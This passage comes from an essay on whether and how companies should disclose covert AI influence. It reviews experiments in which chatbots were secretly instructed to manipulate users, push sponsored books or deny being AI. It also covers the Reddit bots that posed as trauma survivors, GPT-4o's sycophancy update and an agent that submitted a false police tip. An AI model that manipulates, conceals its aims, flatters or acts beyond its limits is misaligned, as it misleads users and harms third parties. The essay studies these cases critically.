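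None of this separates the effect of being deceived from the effect of finding out, but one experiment did. Its researchers repeated an earlier deceptive study and told only half of the participants straight away that it had deceived them. Participants reported little harm from the deception, but those who knew about it became more suspicious than those who did not, and the difference lasted three months. So disclosure does reduce trust. But the uninformed participants had been through the same deception and kept their trust only because they didn't know about it, so their higher trust was less warranted.

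The psychologist Herbert Kelman warned in 1967 that deceptive research would make participants ever more distrustful and further research ever harder. Economists effectively banned deception from their experiments because of this kind of worry. As Hertwig and Ortmann explain the reasoning, participants' expectation of honesty is a common good. A researcher who deceives participants makes one experiment more convenient but weakens the trust that everyone running later experiments needs.

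Kelman's prediction did not come true. Hertwig and Ortmann suggest this is partly because psychology departments keep recruiting new students from introductory courses, who have not yet been deceived. But the people who receive a disclosure from an AI company this year will mostly be the same people who use AI assistants next year, so findings from students who take part in a handful of experiments may understate the effect of repeated disclosures.

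Jamison and colleagues tested the economists' worry in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008). They deceived some participants, told them so, and invited everyone back for another study. They reported differences in who returned and, to a lesser extent, in how people behaved. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser describe these differences as weak in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (2022), and note that only about 55% of participants came back. A replication that lost 8% of its participants found no difference in behaviour.

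Rahwan and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with more than 2,000 paid online workers instead of students. Participants reported the results of coin flips or die rolls and earned more for some results than for others, so they could profit by lying. The researchers gave some of them a false purpose for the study. In the second experiment, they told one group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns" to make them suspicious. Neither the false purpose nor the suspicion made people noticeably more or less honest.

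Among the same workers, though, those who remembered past deceptions were more suspicious, and 31% of the 132 who remembered none expected to lose trust in researchers if they were deceived. These are again self-reports, and the 31% were predicting how they would react. A false statement about a study's purpose is also among the mildest deceptions, much milder than harmful advice from a chatbot.

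### A chatbot with a harmful aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured trust in one deceptive chatbot separately from trust in AI assistants in general. They recruited 488 American adults online and used this procedure:

1. Each participant rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). She also rated AI assistants in general.
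2. She picked a topic from a short list on which her ratings had been low, and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer her toward a harmful aim. Someone who asked about managing money, for instance, might be nudged toward high-risk decisions.
3. For 238 participants, chosen at random, an interface called DISARM disclosed the manipulation as it happened. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window.
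4. Everyone rated the statement again, and then rated the chatbot and its advice.
5. The researchers told everyone that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate, and revealed its hidden aim. Participants then rated the advice and AI assistants in general a second time, and received a full debriefing.

The disclosures began after the chatbot's third reply, with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. A participant who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting her, and the hidden aim it might serve. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so no software had to detect manipulation from the text alone.

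In the ordinary chat, beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim. With the disclosures they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference, because people who start with low ratings tend to give slightly higher ones the second time anyway. Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the statement again after the debriefing, so nobody knows whether it undid the 15-point shift in the ordinary-chat group.

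Trust in the chatbot fell sharply. On a seven-point scale, participants who saw the disclosures rated it 3.51 for good intentions, compared with 5.02 in the ordinary chat, and 2.81 for being ethical, compared with 4.59. Its capability rating fell less, from 5.09 to 4.09. The researchers had built this chatbot to steer people toward harm, so the lower ratings were warranted.

The table shows what participants thought of its advice before and after they learned the hidden aim, on a scale from 1 to 7.

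| Rating of the advice | Ordinary chat: before | Ordinary chat: after | With disclosures: before | With disclosures: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

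The debriefing lowered both groups' opinions of the advice. It had a larger effect on the ordinary-chat group's ratings of accuracy, balance and bias, presumably because they hadn't known about the manipulation. But even after learning that the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, that group was still more willing to act on its advice (3.63) than the other group had been before the debriefing (3.23).

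There are several possible reasons. They had rated the same advice a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to seem consistent. The disclosures pointed to particular phrases, while the debriefing revealed only the general aim and that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics. The advice may also have still seemed right to people whose beliefs had already changed, as happened with the students who had explained the firefighter data. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

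People can also distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice. The disclosures lowered participants' rating of the chatbot as ethical by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their willingness to act on its advice by only 0.52. In the conversations with disclosures, about 40% of participants' messages contained no pushback, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. This is partly a result of the design, since participants had to send at least seven messages and couldn't leave the conversation, which a sensible person might otherwise do.

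Smith and colleagues also worry about what they call a "protective honeypot", where an interface that keeps pointing out manipulation may reassure people that it is safe to carry on talking. If so, disclosure could lower trust in the chatbot while creating unwarranted trust in the product as a whole.

### Trust in other AI assistants

General trust in AI also fell. The table shows average agreement with four statements, again on a scale from 1 to 7, before the study and after participants learned the chatbot's aim.

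| Statement about AI assistants in general | Ordinary chat | With disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

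Seven of the eight declines were statistically significant. The exception was in the ordinary-chat group, whose belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind barely changed. The size of the change differed reliably between the two groups only on that statement.

Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative chatbot eroded general trust whether or not people saw the disclosures. But everyone was debriefed about the manipulation before giving the second set of ratings, so the data can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the debriefing. The debriefing probably caused much of the loss of trust in the ordinary-chat group. Just before it, members of that group had rated the chatbot's good intentions at 5.02, so they had mostly not noticed anything wrong.

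Researchers could test how debriefing affects trust in AI assistants in general, without leaving anyone deceived, by questioning half of the participants just before the debriefing and the other half just after it. Adding a group that talked to an honest chatbot would show how much ratings drift without manipulation.

Whether the loss of trust was warranted depends on the statement. It seems sensible for people who have just seen how easily an assistant can hide an aim to be less willing to act on advice without checking it. They also have fair reason to doubt that assistants are always honest about what they are doing. But one chatbot that researchers built to be harmful is poor evidence that assistants in general give incompetent advice, so the fall in trust on that statement seems less warranted.

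General trust fell by a fairly small amount, at most 0.57 points, while the two groups differed by 1.5 points or more in how they rated this chatbot's intentions, ethics, sincerity and reliability. That suggests people mostly blamed this particular chatbot, although they gave the general ratings within minutes of the debriefing and may have felt differently a month later. The disclosures may also have made people warier of everything on the screen, including helpful replies. A test of warranted trust would have to check whether the same people still took good advice from an honest assistant afterwards.

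### Learning how a companion worked

Trust in an adviser depends mainly on whether its advice is good. People who talk to a chatbot for company may also trust that its interest in them is more than a technique, and a disclosure can end that trust even if all the facts the chatbot gave them were correct.

For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults chat with it over about a month. Before each session, one AI model read the person's earlier chats, updated a profile of them and set goals for the conversation. A second model then chatted with the person. Day's strategy was either to keep probing a subject even when the person tried to deflect, or to act bored and change the subject. The participants did not know about either strategy.

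The researchers disclosed all this in stages during an interview. Participants first talked about memorable moments and looked at other people's chats, then learned what Day had been trying to do in each of their own conversations. They also saw its instructions and the profile it had kept of them. Some felt empowered by this, while others felt what Yun and colleagues call "puppet-string" disenchantment.

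The disenchanted participants may have had good reason to feel that way. The researchers had told Day to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could have eaten leftover pizza, Day replied that it wasn't an AI. Anyone who believed Day was curious about her life was mistaking instructed behavior for real interest. Losing that belief makes her trust more warranted, but it may spoil a month of conversations she had enjoyed, and there is no accurate version of those conversations to replace them.

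The study can't show how common either reaction would be. Its participants were 24 years old on average and came through the researchers' contacts, and it had no comparison groups that received the whole disclosure at once or no disclosure.

Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", in which a chatbot explains its aims and memory when the user asks, so that people can enjoy the illusion and still check the facts behind it. This suits someone who knows she is talking to an engineered character and doesn't want to be reminded in every message. But it is a poor safeguard against covert influence, because users who don't suspect they are being influenced have no reason to ask.

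## Regret, harm and the chance to undo a choice

By the time someone learns that a chatbot secretly steered her, she may have bought the product or followed the advice. She may regret the choice. She may also resent how the company treated her, even if she doesn't regret the choice. If she can still change the choice and thinks it worth the trouble, she may do so.

Regret, harm and the chance to undo a choice don't always go together. A reader can love a novel and be furious that the publisher paid to have the chatbot recommend it. A saver can regret buying the company's fund but stay in it because leaving means paying a fee. Someone else may be angry enough to return a product she likes. So a company can't tell from returns alone which customers have a complaint or which purchases were bad.

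### Choosing a book with a paid adviser

The best evidence on whether people change their choices comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States to choose a book, which the participants expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles priced at $7.40 on average. The software had randomly picked a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored, so those books should have been no better or worse than the others.

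The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first in each set of five, but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chat:** the chatbot had a secret instruction to push the sponsored book.
- **Labelled chat:** the chatbot pushed the sponsored book just as hard, but the researchers had warned people about the promotion and the book carried a "Sponsored" label.
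- **Subtle chat:** the chatbot had a secret instruction to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion.

The chatbots ran on five different models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no clear difference. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and offered the same swap again.

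| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept the book after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

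The secret instruction had a far larger effect than the switch from search to chat. Labels and a warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

After the debriefing, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, a change indistinguishable from zero. Only about 35% of people had kept their book before the debriefing, so a 5-point drop is a net loss of about one keeper in seven. In the persuasive chat group, 152 of 404 people kept the book at first. After the debriefing, 26 of them switched to the dollar and 5 people switched from the dollar to the book, a net loss of 21 keepers, or 14%. In the search group, the net loss was 5 out of 133, or 4%.

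Salvi and colleagues suggest that people's trust in a chatbot may be especially fragile once they learn of its commercial aim. A simpler explanation is that more people in the persuasive chat group had picked a sponsored book, and the debriefing was bad news mainly for them. That group had 2.7 times as many such people as the search group, and 2.6 times as many people who gave up their book (26 against 10). People may therefore react about equally to learning that a search page or a chatbot had favoured their choice. The published counts can't settle this, because they don't separate people with sponsored books from the rest, and ten people is a very small number.

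For the same reason, the one-in-seven figure probably understates the reaction among people whose book was sponsored. If they were as likely as everyone else to keep their book at first, and all 26 people who later gave theirs up had a sponsored one, then more than a quarter of those who first kept a sponsored book changed their minds.

### Why most people kept the book

Even so, of the 152 people in the persuasive chat who had kept their book, 126 kept it a second time. The most favorable explanation is that they liked it. Before the debriefing, people in the persuasive chat were about as confident as the search group that the book suited them (3.79 against 3.85 out of 5), and about as likely to say they would read it within a month. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. This is plausible for popular novels, since a reader's second choice may be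 nearly as good as her first. Such conviction would be less reassuring if the product were a pension or a medicine.

A reader can also like her book without having had a fair choice. The chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, but warnings about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them best predicted success. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. In the persuasive chat, sponsored books got 67 more words of description on average. A reader who learns that her novel was sponsored still doesn't know whether she would have preferred one that the chatbot dismissed in one sentence.

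People may also have rationalised their choice. The chatbots often explained why the sponsored book suited that particular reader, and readers would still have those reasons after the debriefing, just as the students who had explained the firefighter data still had their explanations. They had also turned down a dollar for the book a few minutes earlier and may not have wanted to seem inconsistent. The experiment doesn't show whether they were rationalising or simply liked the book.

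The test was also weak. Almost two thirds of participants had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to give up. The rest could swap their book for a dollar but not for a different book. For them, however, the test may have been fairly sensitive. In a pilot, nearly everyone preferred $2 to the book, which suggests that most people who kept the book valued it at between $1 and $2, so a small loss of enthusiasm could have led them to take the dollar.

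The best reason not to treat the 126 as satisfied is that the test was weak. A better experiment would show people the same books again after the debriefing, with the catalogue's descriptions, and let them choose again. If the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61% to 27%, the share in the neutral chat, the residual effect would be zero. If it stayed well above 27%, some of the influence would have survived, since the sponsored books were no better than the others. People in the neutral chat would also need a second choice, because people may stick with a first choice whether or not anyone influenced it.

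### Why a warning did not soften the news

The share of people keeping their book fell after the researchers told them it was sponsored, even in the labelled chat, where they had already seen "Sponsored" on the book. The drop was 5.0 points there and 5.2 points in the persuasive chat. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the true effects could differ somewhat.

Salvi and colleagues think that the label identified the book as sponsored but did not help people recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Consistent with this, only 40% of the labelled group said they had noticed any bias, although some may not have counted an announced promotion as bias. The label also did not restrain the chatbot, which disparaged the other books about as much as before and occasionally presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. The debriefing therefore still gave this group new information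 by presenting the whole experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

The number of sponsored books people chose may also matter. The labelled group chose almost as many as the persuasive-chat group, so the debriefing concerned almost as many people.

The debriefing by Smith and colleagues also made people less willing to act on the chatbot's advice, even if they had seen its tactics flagged. For those who had seen the flags, the drop was not significantly smaller than in the ordinary chat. In written comments, they more often said the debriefing confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often described it as news. Having a suspicion confirmed apparently changes some people's plans.

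A "Sponsored" label therefore leaves nothing to disclose later only if the assistant also describes the alternatives fairly.

### What a company should offer

Northern Illinois University lets deceived participants withdraw their data, and so take back what the researcher gained from the deception. A company that secretly steers a customer usually gains a sale, and perhaps a record of her tastes, so the nearest equivalent is to let her cancel the sale and withdraw the record.

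A refund is the simplest remedy for a sale. The company should pay it without asking the customer to prove that the influence changed her mind. More than half of the people who chose a sponsored book in the persuasive chat would probably have chosen something else in the neutral chat, but nobody can tell which ones. The company also shouldn't make the refund conditional on customers closing their accounts or promising not to complain. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* gives researchers a sample debriefing in which participants who refuse the use of their data still receive their full $15.

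Reversing some choices takes more than a refund. The saver needs to move her money, and the company should cover the fees. The woman who left her job because a chatbot flattered her café plan may not get the job back, and a voter can't recast a vote. A disclosure that arrives after such a decision can offer an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it can't reverse the decision.

A refund also doesn't correct a reader's view of the alternatives, so she may spend it on the same book. She needs the company to show her the options again, described evenhandedly and without her earlier choice preselected. This needn't require a second AI system. The neutral chat used the descriptions already in the catalogue, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book did not differ significantly between that chat and the search group.

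Stored preferences are easier to overlook. If a shopping assistant persuades someone to choose a sponsored thriller and then records that she likes thrillers, it may keep recommending them long after the publisher stops paying. The company should delete whatever it inferred from the slanted conversations, or at least let her correct it. After their study of the companion chatbot, Yun and colleagues let participants withdraw their data or keep a copy. A company should offer the user a copy of her transcript before deleting anything, because it is her own evidence of what happened. If the company has already trained a model on her conversations, deleting the files won't necessarily remove their effect.

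These remedies mostly address regret. Someone who resents the influence but likes the book doesn't want a refund. The company owes her something closer to the explanation and apology that *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* calls for. None of this helps the writers who lost sales because the chatbot disparaged their books in conversations they weren't part of.

### When the truth hurts

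Disclosure can itself do harm. Oregon State University warns researchers that participants may feel forced to learn things about themselves that they would rather not have known. This is called inflicted insight, and the university cites a 1985 article by the psychologist Diana Baumrind for it. Milgram's experiment is a clear example. A proper debriefing would have told a participant that he had not shocked anyone, but it could not have corrected his belief that he had been willing to, because that belief was true.

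An AI company could also inflict insight by showing people unwelcome things about themselves. It is mildly embarrassing to learn that a chatbot talked you into choosing a novel, but worse to learn that a companion chatbot kept you talking because its operator had classified you as lonely, or that flattery worked on you every time. The more fully a company explains why its influence worked, the more it may reveal to people about their own weaknesses.

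A disclosure can ease regret partly by attributing the choice to the situation rather than the person. Oregon State University asks researchers to try to convince participants that their behaviour came from the circumstances of the experiment and not from their character. A company can often do this truthfully by sharing group figures. A reader who feels foolish about choosing a sponsored novel may feel better on learning that 61% of people in her position chose one too. *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* offers weak evidence that a good debriefing relieves the harm people feel, though Miketta and Friese found that hurt feelings can persist even after a careful one.

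Some universities allow researchers not to tell participants that they were deceived. According to Radford University, a debriefing may be inappropriate if revealing the deception could do more harm than the deception did. The University of Pittsburgh's *Waivers* lets the review board decide that a debriefing is inappropriate if it would create an unreasonable risk of harm "without some type of benefit".

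Pittsburgh's test suits AI better than Radford's. An influence that the user never notices may seem to have done no harm, so under Radford's comparison even slight distress from being told could justify silence. Pittsburgh's board must also ask what the person would gain from knowing, and someone who still uses the assistant or still holds the fund has a lot to gain.

The case for silence is strongest when the person has nothing left to decide. A hypothetical example is a widower who talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year after his wife died, not knowing that the operator had told it to prolong conversations. He has since cancelled his subscription and remembers the chatbot as a comfort. If the company tells him about the instruction now, he could get his money back and might be warier of the next companion app, but he could also lose a memory that helped him, so he might reasonably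 prefer not to know.

The company can't ask him whether he wants to know without revealing that there is something to tell. It could have asked him at the start whether he would want to hear about any hidden influence it later discovered, much as Wendler proposed asking participants to agree to deception in general terms. But this would work only if he chose freely, because nearly everyone would soon have "agreed" not to be told if the company made that the default.

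### Which reasons a company could abuse

Sommers and Miller (2013) examined the usual reasons for skipping a debriefing after deceptive research: participants might talk to future participants, the truth might distress them, and telling them may be impracticable. They concluded that distress alone does not justify skipping it, and that researchers may do so only if debriefing is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having taken part.

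Hardly any covert influence by a chatbot would qualify. A company can usually reach users who have accounts, so the first condition fails. The third would fail almost by definition when disclosure is due, because a reasonable person who knew the truth would have weighed the output differently. Even the widower's case fails, since the company knows his address and many reasonable people would object to what it did. The rule may be too strict in his case, but a looser one would be easy to exploit.

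Distress is the reason for withholding disclosure that is most open to abuse. Much of what people feel on learning that a company deceived them is anger at the company. The company could call that anger harm to their wellbeing and say it is staying silent for their sake. The truth also tends to hurt more when the deception was worse, so treating distress as a reason for silence would protect the worst conduct most. The same problem arises when a company cites the expected loss of trust as a reason not to disclose.

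A company could also make disclosure impracticable by keeping no logs or contact details. Companies can have good privacy reasons to keep few records, so a lack of records doesn't prove bad faith. But a company that can't contact individuals can still publish a notice of what its chatbot did and when.

Claims that an influence was harmless also need checking. A company could point out that most readers who had kept their sponsored book did so again after the debriefing, without mentioning that the only thing they could exchange it for was a dollar. Companies rarely have an honest equivalent of Milgram's worry about future participants, because a company that fears its customers will warn each other about hidden steering usually wants to keep steering them.

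Universities have some protection against this kind of reasoning because the researcher doesn't make the final decision. At Oregon State University, a request to drop both the debriefing and the offer to withdraw data goes to the full review board. The 1982 code that Athabasca University reproduces also gave researchers who withheld information a special responsibility to monitor the study and make sure participants came to no harm. A company that kept quiet for its users' good normally wouldn't need an outside board's approval, and it could hardly monitor the widower's welfare once he had left.

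A debriefing can usually spare people pain without hiding the deception. Oregon State University gives the example of a student recruited for a study of group behaviour because an earlier test found "negative" traits in him, and suggests that the debriefing might leave out how the researchers selected him. Similarly, a company that offers a companion chatbot could tell a user that it had instructed the chatbot to prolong their conversations, and let him decide whether to open the profile in which he was described as lonely.

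## When to tell people, and who should do it

A company that has decided to disclose an influence can tell people before the conversation, during it, directly afterwards, or weeks or months later. Early disclosure seems better because it helps people discount what they hear. A late disclosure may still correct a belief, but it can't undo a resignation or a vote. However, a company can only disclose what it knows. It knows about a hidden instruction from the day it writes one, but it may take weeks to find out that its model learned to flatter users during training.

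### A notice before the conversation

The best evidence on early notices comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They recruited 1,500 UK adults online in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply, and used this procedure:

1. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked policies on which chatbots were fairly persuasive in an earlier study.
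2. A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that they were about to talk to a chatbot. The rest saw the same card with a notice of intent. It warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.
3. Everyone exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy with facts and evidence. The researchers presented it as outreach from a campaign. People who had seen a card also saw a short banner above and below the chat.
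4. Participants rated the policy again, and then the chatbot and the campaign.

The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, received no information about which card a person had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments to the card.

| | No label | AI label | AI label and notice of intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift toward the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
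| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Correctly remembered the label or notice afterwards | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for starting attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a difference of 0.06 points between the first two groups and could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Compared with the label alone, the notice of intent cut the shift by about 6.8 points (plus or minus 2.4), which is roughly half of the chatbot's effect, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The estimated effect had the same direction on all 60 policies, although the method pulls each policy's estimate toward the average.

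People who had read the notice seem to have argued back more. They reported looking for flaws in the arguments more often (by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale) and were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them (by 0.71 points). They were hardly angrier. They answered these questions after rating the policy, so people whose opinions had changed less might have described themselves as more critical for that reason. The open disagreement in the chat is more useful evidence because it came before the final rating, but the researchers found it by searching for a short list of phrases, and most people used none of them.

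It is hard to say whether the remaining 6.3 points are a failure. Someone who hears good evidence from an interested party should still change their view a little, and the experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, so we can't tell how much. The notice also didn't identify which of the chatbot's claims were wrong, so people may have discounted true claims as well as false ones.

Other warnings have had less effect, both in the conspiracy conversations that Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran and in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. One difference is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose, which is much more pointed than a general warning. But they tested the notice as a whole, so nobody knows which part produced the effect. An easy test would be to show half of the participants a version without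 the line about concealment.

A notice of intent has drawbacks, some of them for the campaign. Participants who read the notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable than those who saw only the AI label did, and they favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. Each difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label did not have these effects. A campaign that is free to choose will therefore prefer the AI label, which also leaves its influence intact.

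A health service that announces that its chatbot is meant to encourage vaccination may persuade fewer people, even if everything the chatbot tells them is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that people may get used to such notices and stop reacting. Their experiment required participants to stay for at least two rounds, so it can't measure how many people would leave after reading the notice.

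### Why the speaker's aim matters more than its nature

The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group recognised this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label later claimed to remember one. Shoppers would likewise learn nothing from a badge identifying a sales assistant as human, but they would learn a good deal if it disclosed that he earns commission on a single brand of television.

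Most users know they are talking to a chatbot, but not that it is arguing for somebody, which they need to know to discount what it tells them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that EU Regulation 2024/900 already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, and that people targeted using their personal data must be told the main reasons they were shown an advertisement. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots. They fall under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the kind of label that had no effect in this experiment.

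Identity can still matter where people don't already know it, as on a discussion forum. But earlier studies that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label would help most where an AI system claims human experience it never had. If a bot bases an argument on its supposed years as a trauma counsellor, readers who learn that it is a bot lose most of their reason to believe the argument.

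### During the conversation and directly after it

A notice before the conversation can describe the plan, but not what the chatbot will end up saying. Disclosures during the conversation can name each tactic as the chatbot uses it, and in the DISARM experiment they removed more than three quarters of the shift in belief. But they keep interrupting the conversation, which may make people wary of helpful replies too. Somebody also has to produce them in real time, and an operator who wants the influence to succeed won't do it willingly.

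A correction given right after the conversation can quote every misleading claim and supply what the chatbot left out, because the whole exchange is available. This worked well for the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues had a chatbot promote. A delay of a few minutes probably matters little, since debriefing people sooner made no overall difference in the experiments by Clayton and colleagues. But a correction at this point can't help with a choice the person made during the conversation, such as buying a book. Chatbot users also leave without saying goodbye, so they may not see a correction that appears at the end of a chat.

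Disclosure long after a conversation can still correct beliefs, support a refund claim, and warn people before they use the system again. But by then they may have acted on what they heard, repeated it to friends, or forgotten where it came from. Three recent cases show how much the results of late disclosure can vary.

### The bots on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A covert experiment ran there from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). A University of Zurich team wanted to see whether AI-generated replies could change people's minds, so they reviewed the replies and posted them from dozens of accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the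 bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

According to The Decoder, the 1,783 comments earned 137 "deltas", which users award when a reply has changed or seriously challenged their view.

The researchers carried out their planned disclosure by notifying the forum's moderators, who then told everyone else in a long post on 26 April 2025. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*) and said they would have refused if asked beforehand. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. Reddit's chief legal officer described the research as "improper and highly unethical", and the company announced formal legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*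 (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning.

This was a poor debriefing. Users learned of the deception one to six months after reading the comments, from volunteers who had been deceived themselves. Live Science reports that the researchers also withheld their names from the draft of their results. If researchers answer for a deception by debriefing people, as Miller, Gluck and Wendler argue, someone has to be present to do so.

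A public post also leaves each reader to work out whether one of the accounts had replied to him. The researchers could have done much better by privately messaging the users who had awarded deltas, since they were the people most likely to have been influenced. Each message could have linked to the comment, said that no such counsellor existed, and suggested rereading the argument without relying on her supposed experience. In April those users could still reconsider their opinions, though it was too late to change anything they had already done because of them.

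The team knew from the first comment what it was hiding. Even under the APA's standard, which lets researchers wait until data collection ends, the team should have explained the deception in March.

### Five days of flattery

In spring 2025, OpenAI had to disclose an influence that it had not intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's instructions that night, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

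The cause lay in training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Some of the company's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it.

OpenAI published a short explanation within days and a full one on 2 May. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had called the first "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was more worried by what the episode revealed, telling Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they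 want for it".

OpenAI responded quickly and, by its second post, was candid about its mistakes. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and promised to announce even subtle ones in future. But it addressed both posts to the public. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly users at 500 million, and neither post advised those users to review advice they had received that weekend.

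This hardly mattered for most people, but it would have mattered to the woman with the café plan if she had shown it to ChatGPT on the Saturday. She could have read both posts and learned a lot about reward signals without realising that the praise for her own plan was suspect. If she had not yet resigned, OpenAI could have given her a chance to change her mind without knowing who she was. The company knew the dates, so it could have put a notice above every affected conversation saying that the model had been too agreeable that week, with a button to ask the restored model the same question.

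### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen a person near the scene of an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates and quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

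Claude gave a false statement to people who might have acted on it and who had no way of knowing where it came from. Claude was not, however, steering anyone toward a hidden aim here.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, because Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident and another nine to tell the police. Monitoring therefore matters more here than any deadline for sending notices, since faster detection could have cut the delay by more than two months, while faster notification would have cut it by about a week.

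The notice was the most useful of the three. It went straight to the organisation that had received the false statement, and it was specific enough for the police to find the tip in their records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police confirmed the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

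Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Anthropic said it had notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House. Leaving the names out of the public account seems reasonable, since those who needed to act already knew.

Anthropic judged that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia, this was largely because a spam filter caught the tip. If a detective had received it in July, a notice in October could have led him to drop the lead, but he would already have spent weeks on it.

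### Who should do the telling

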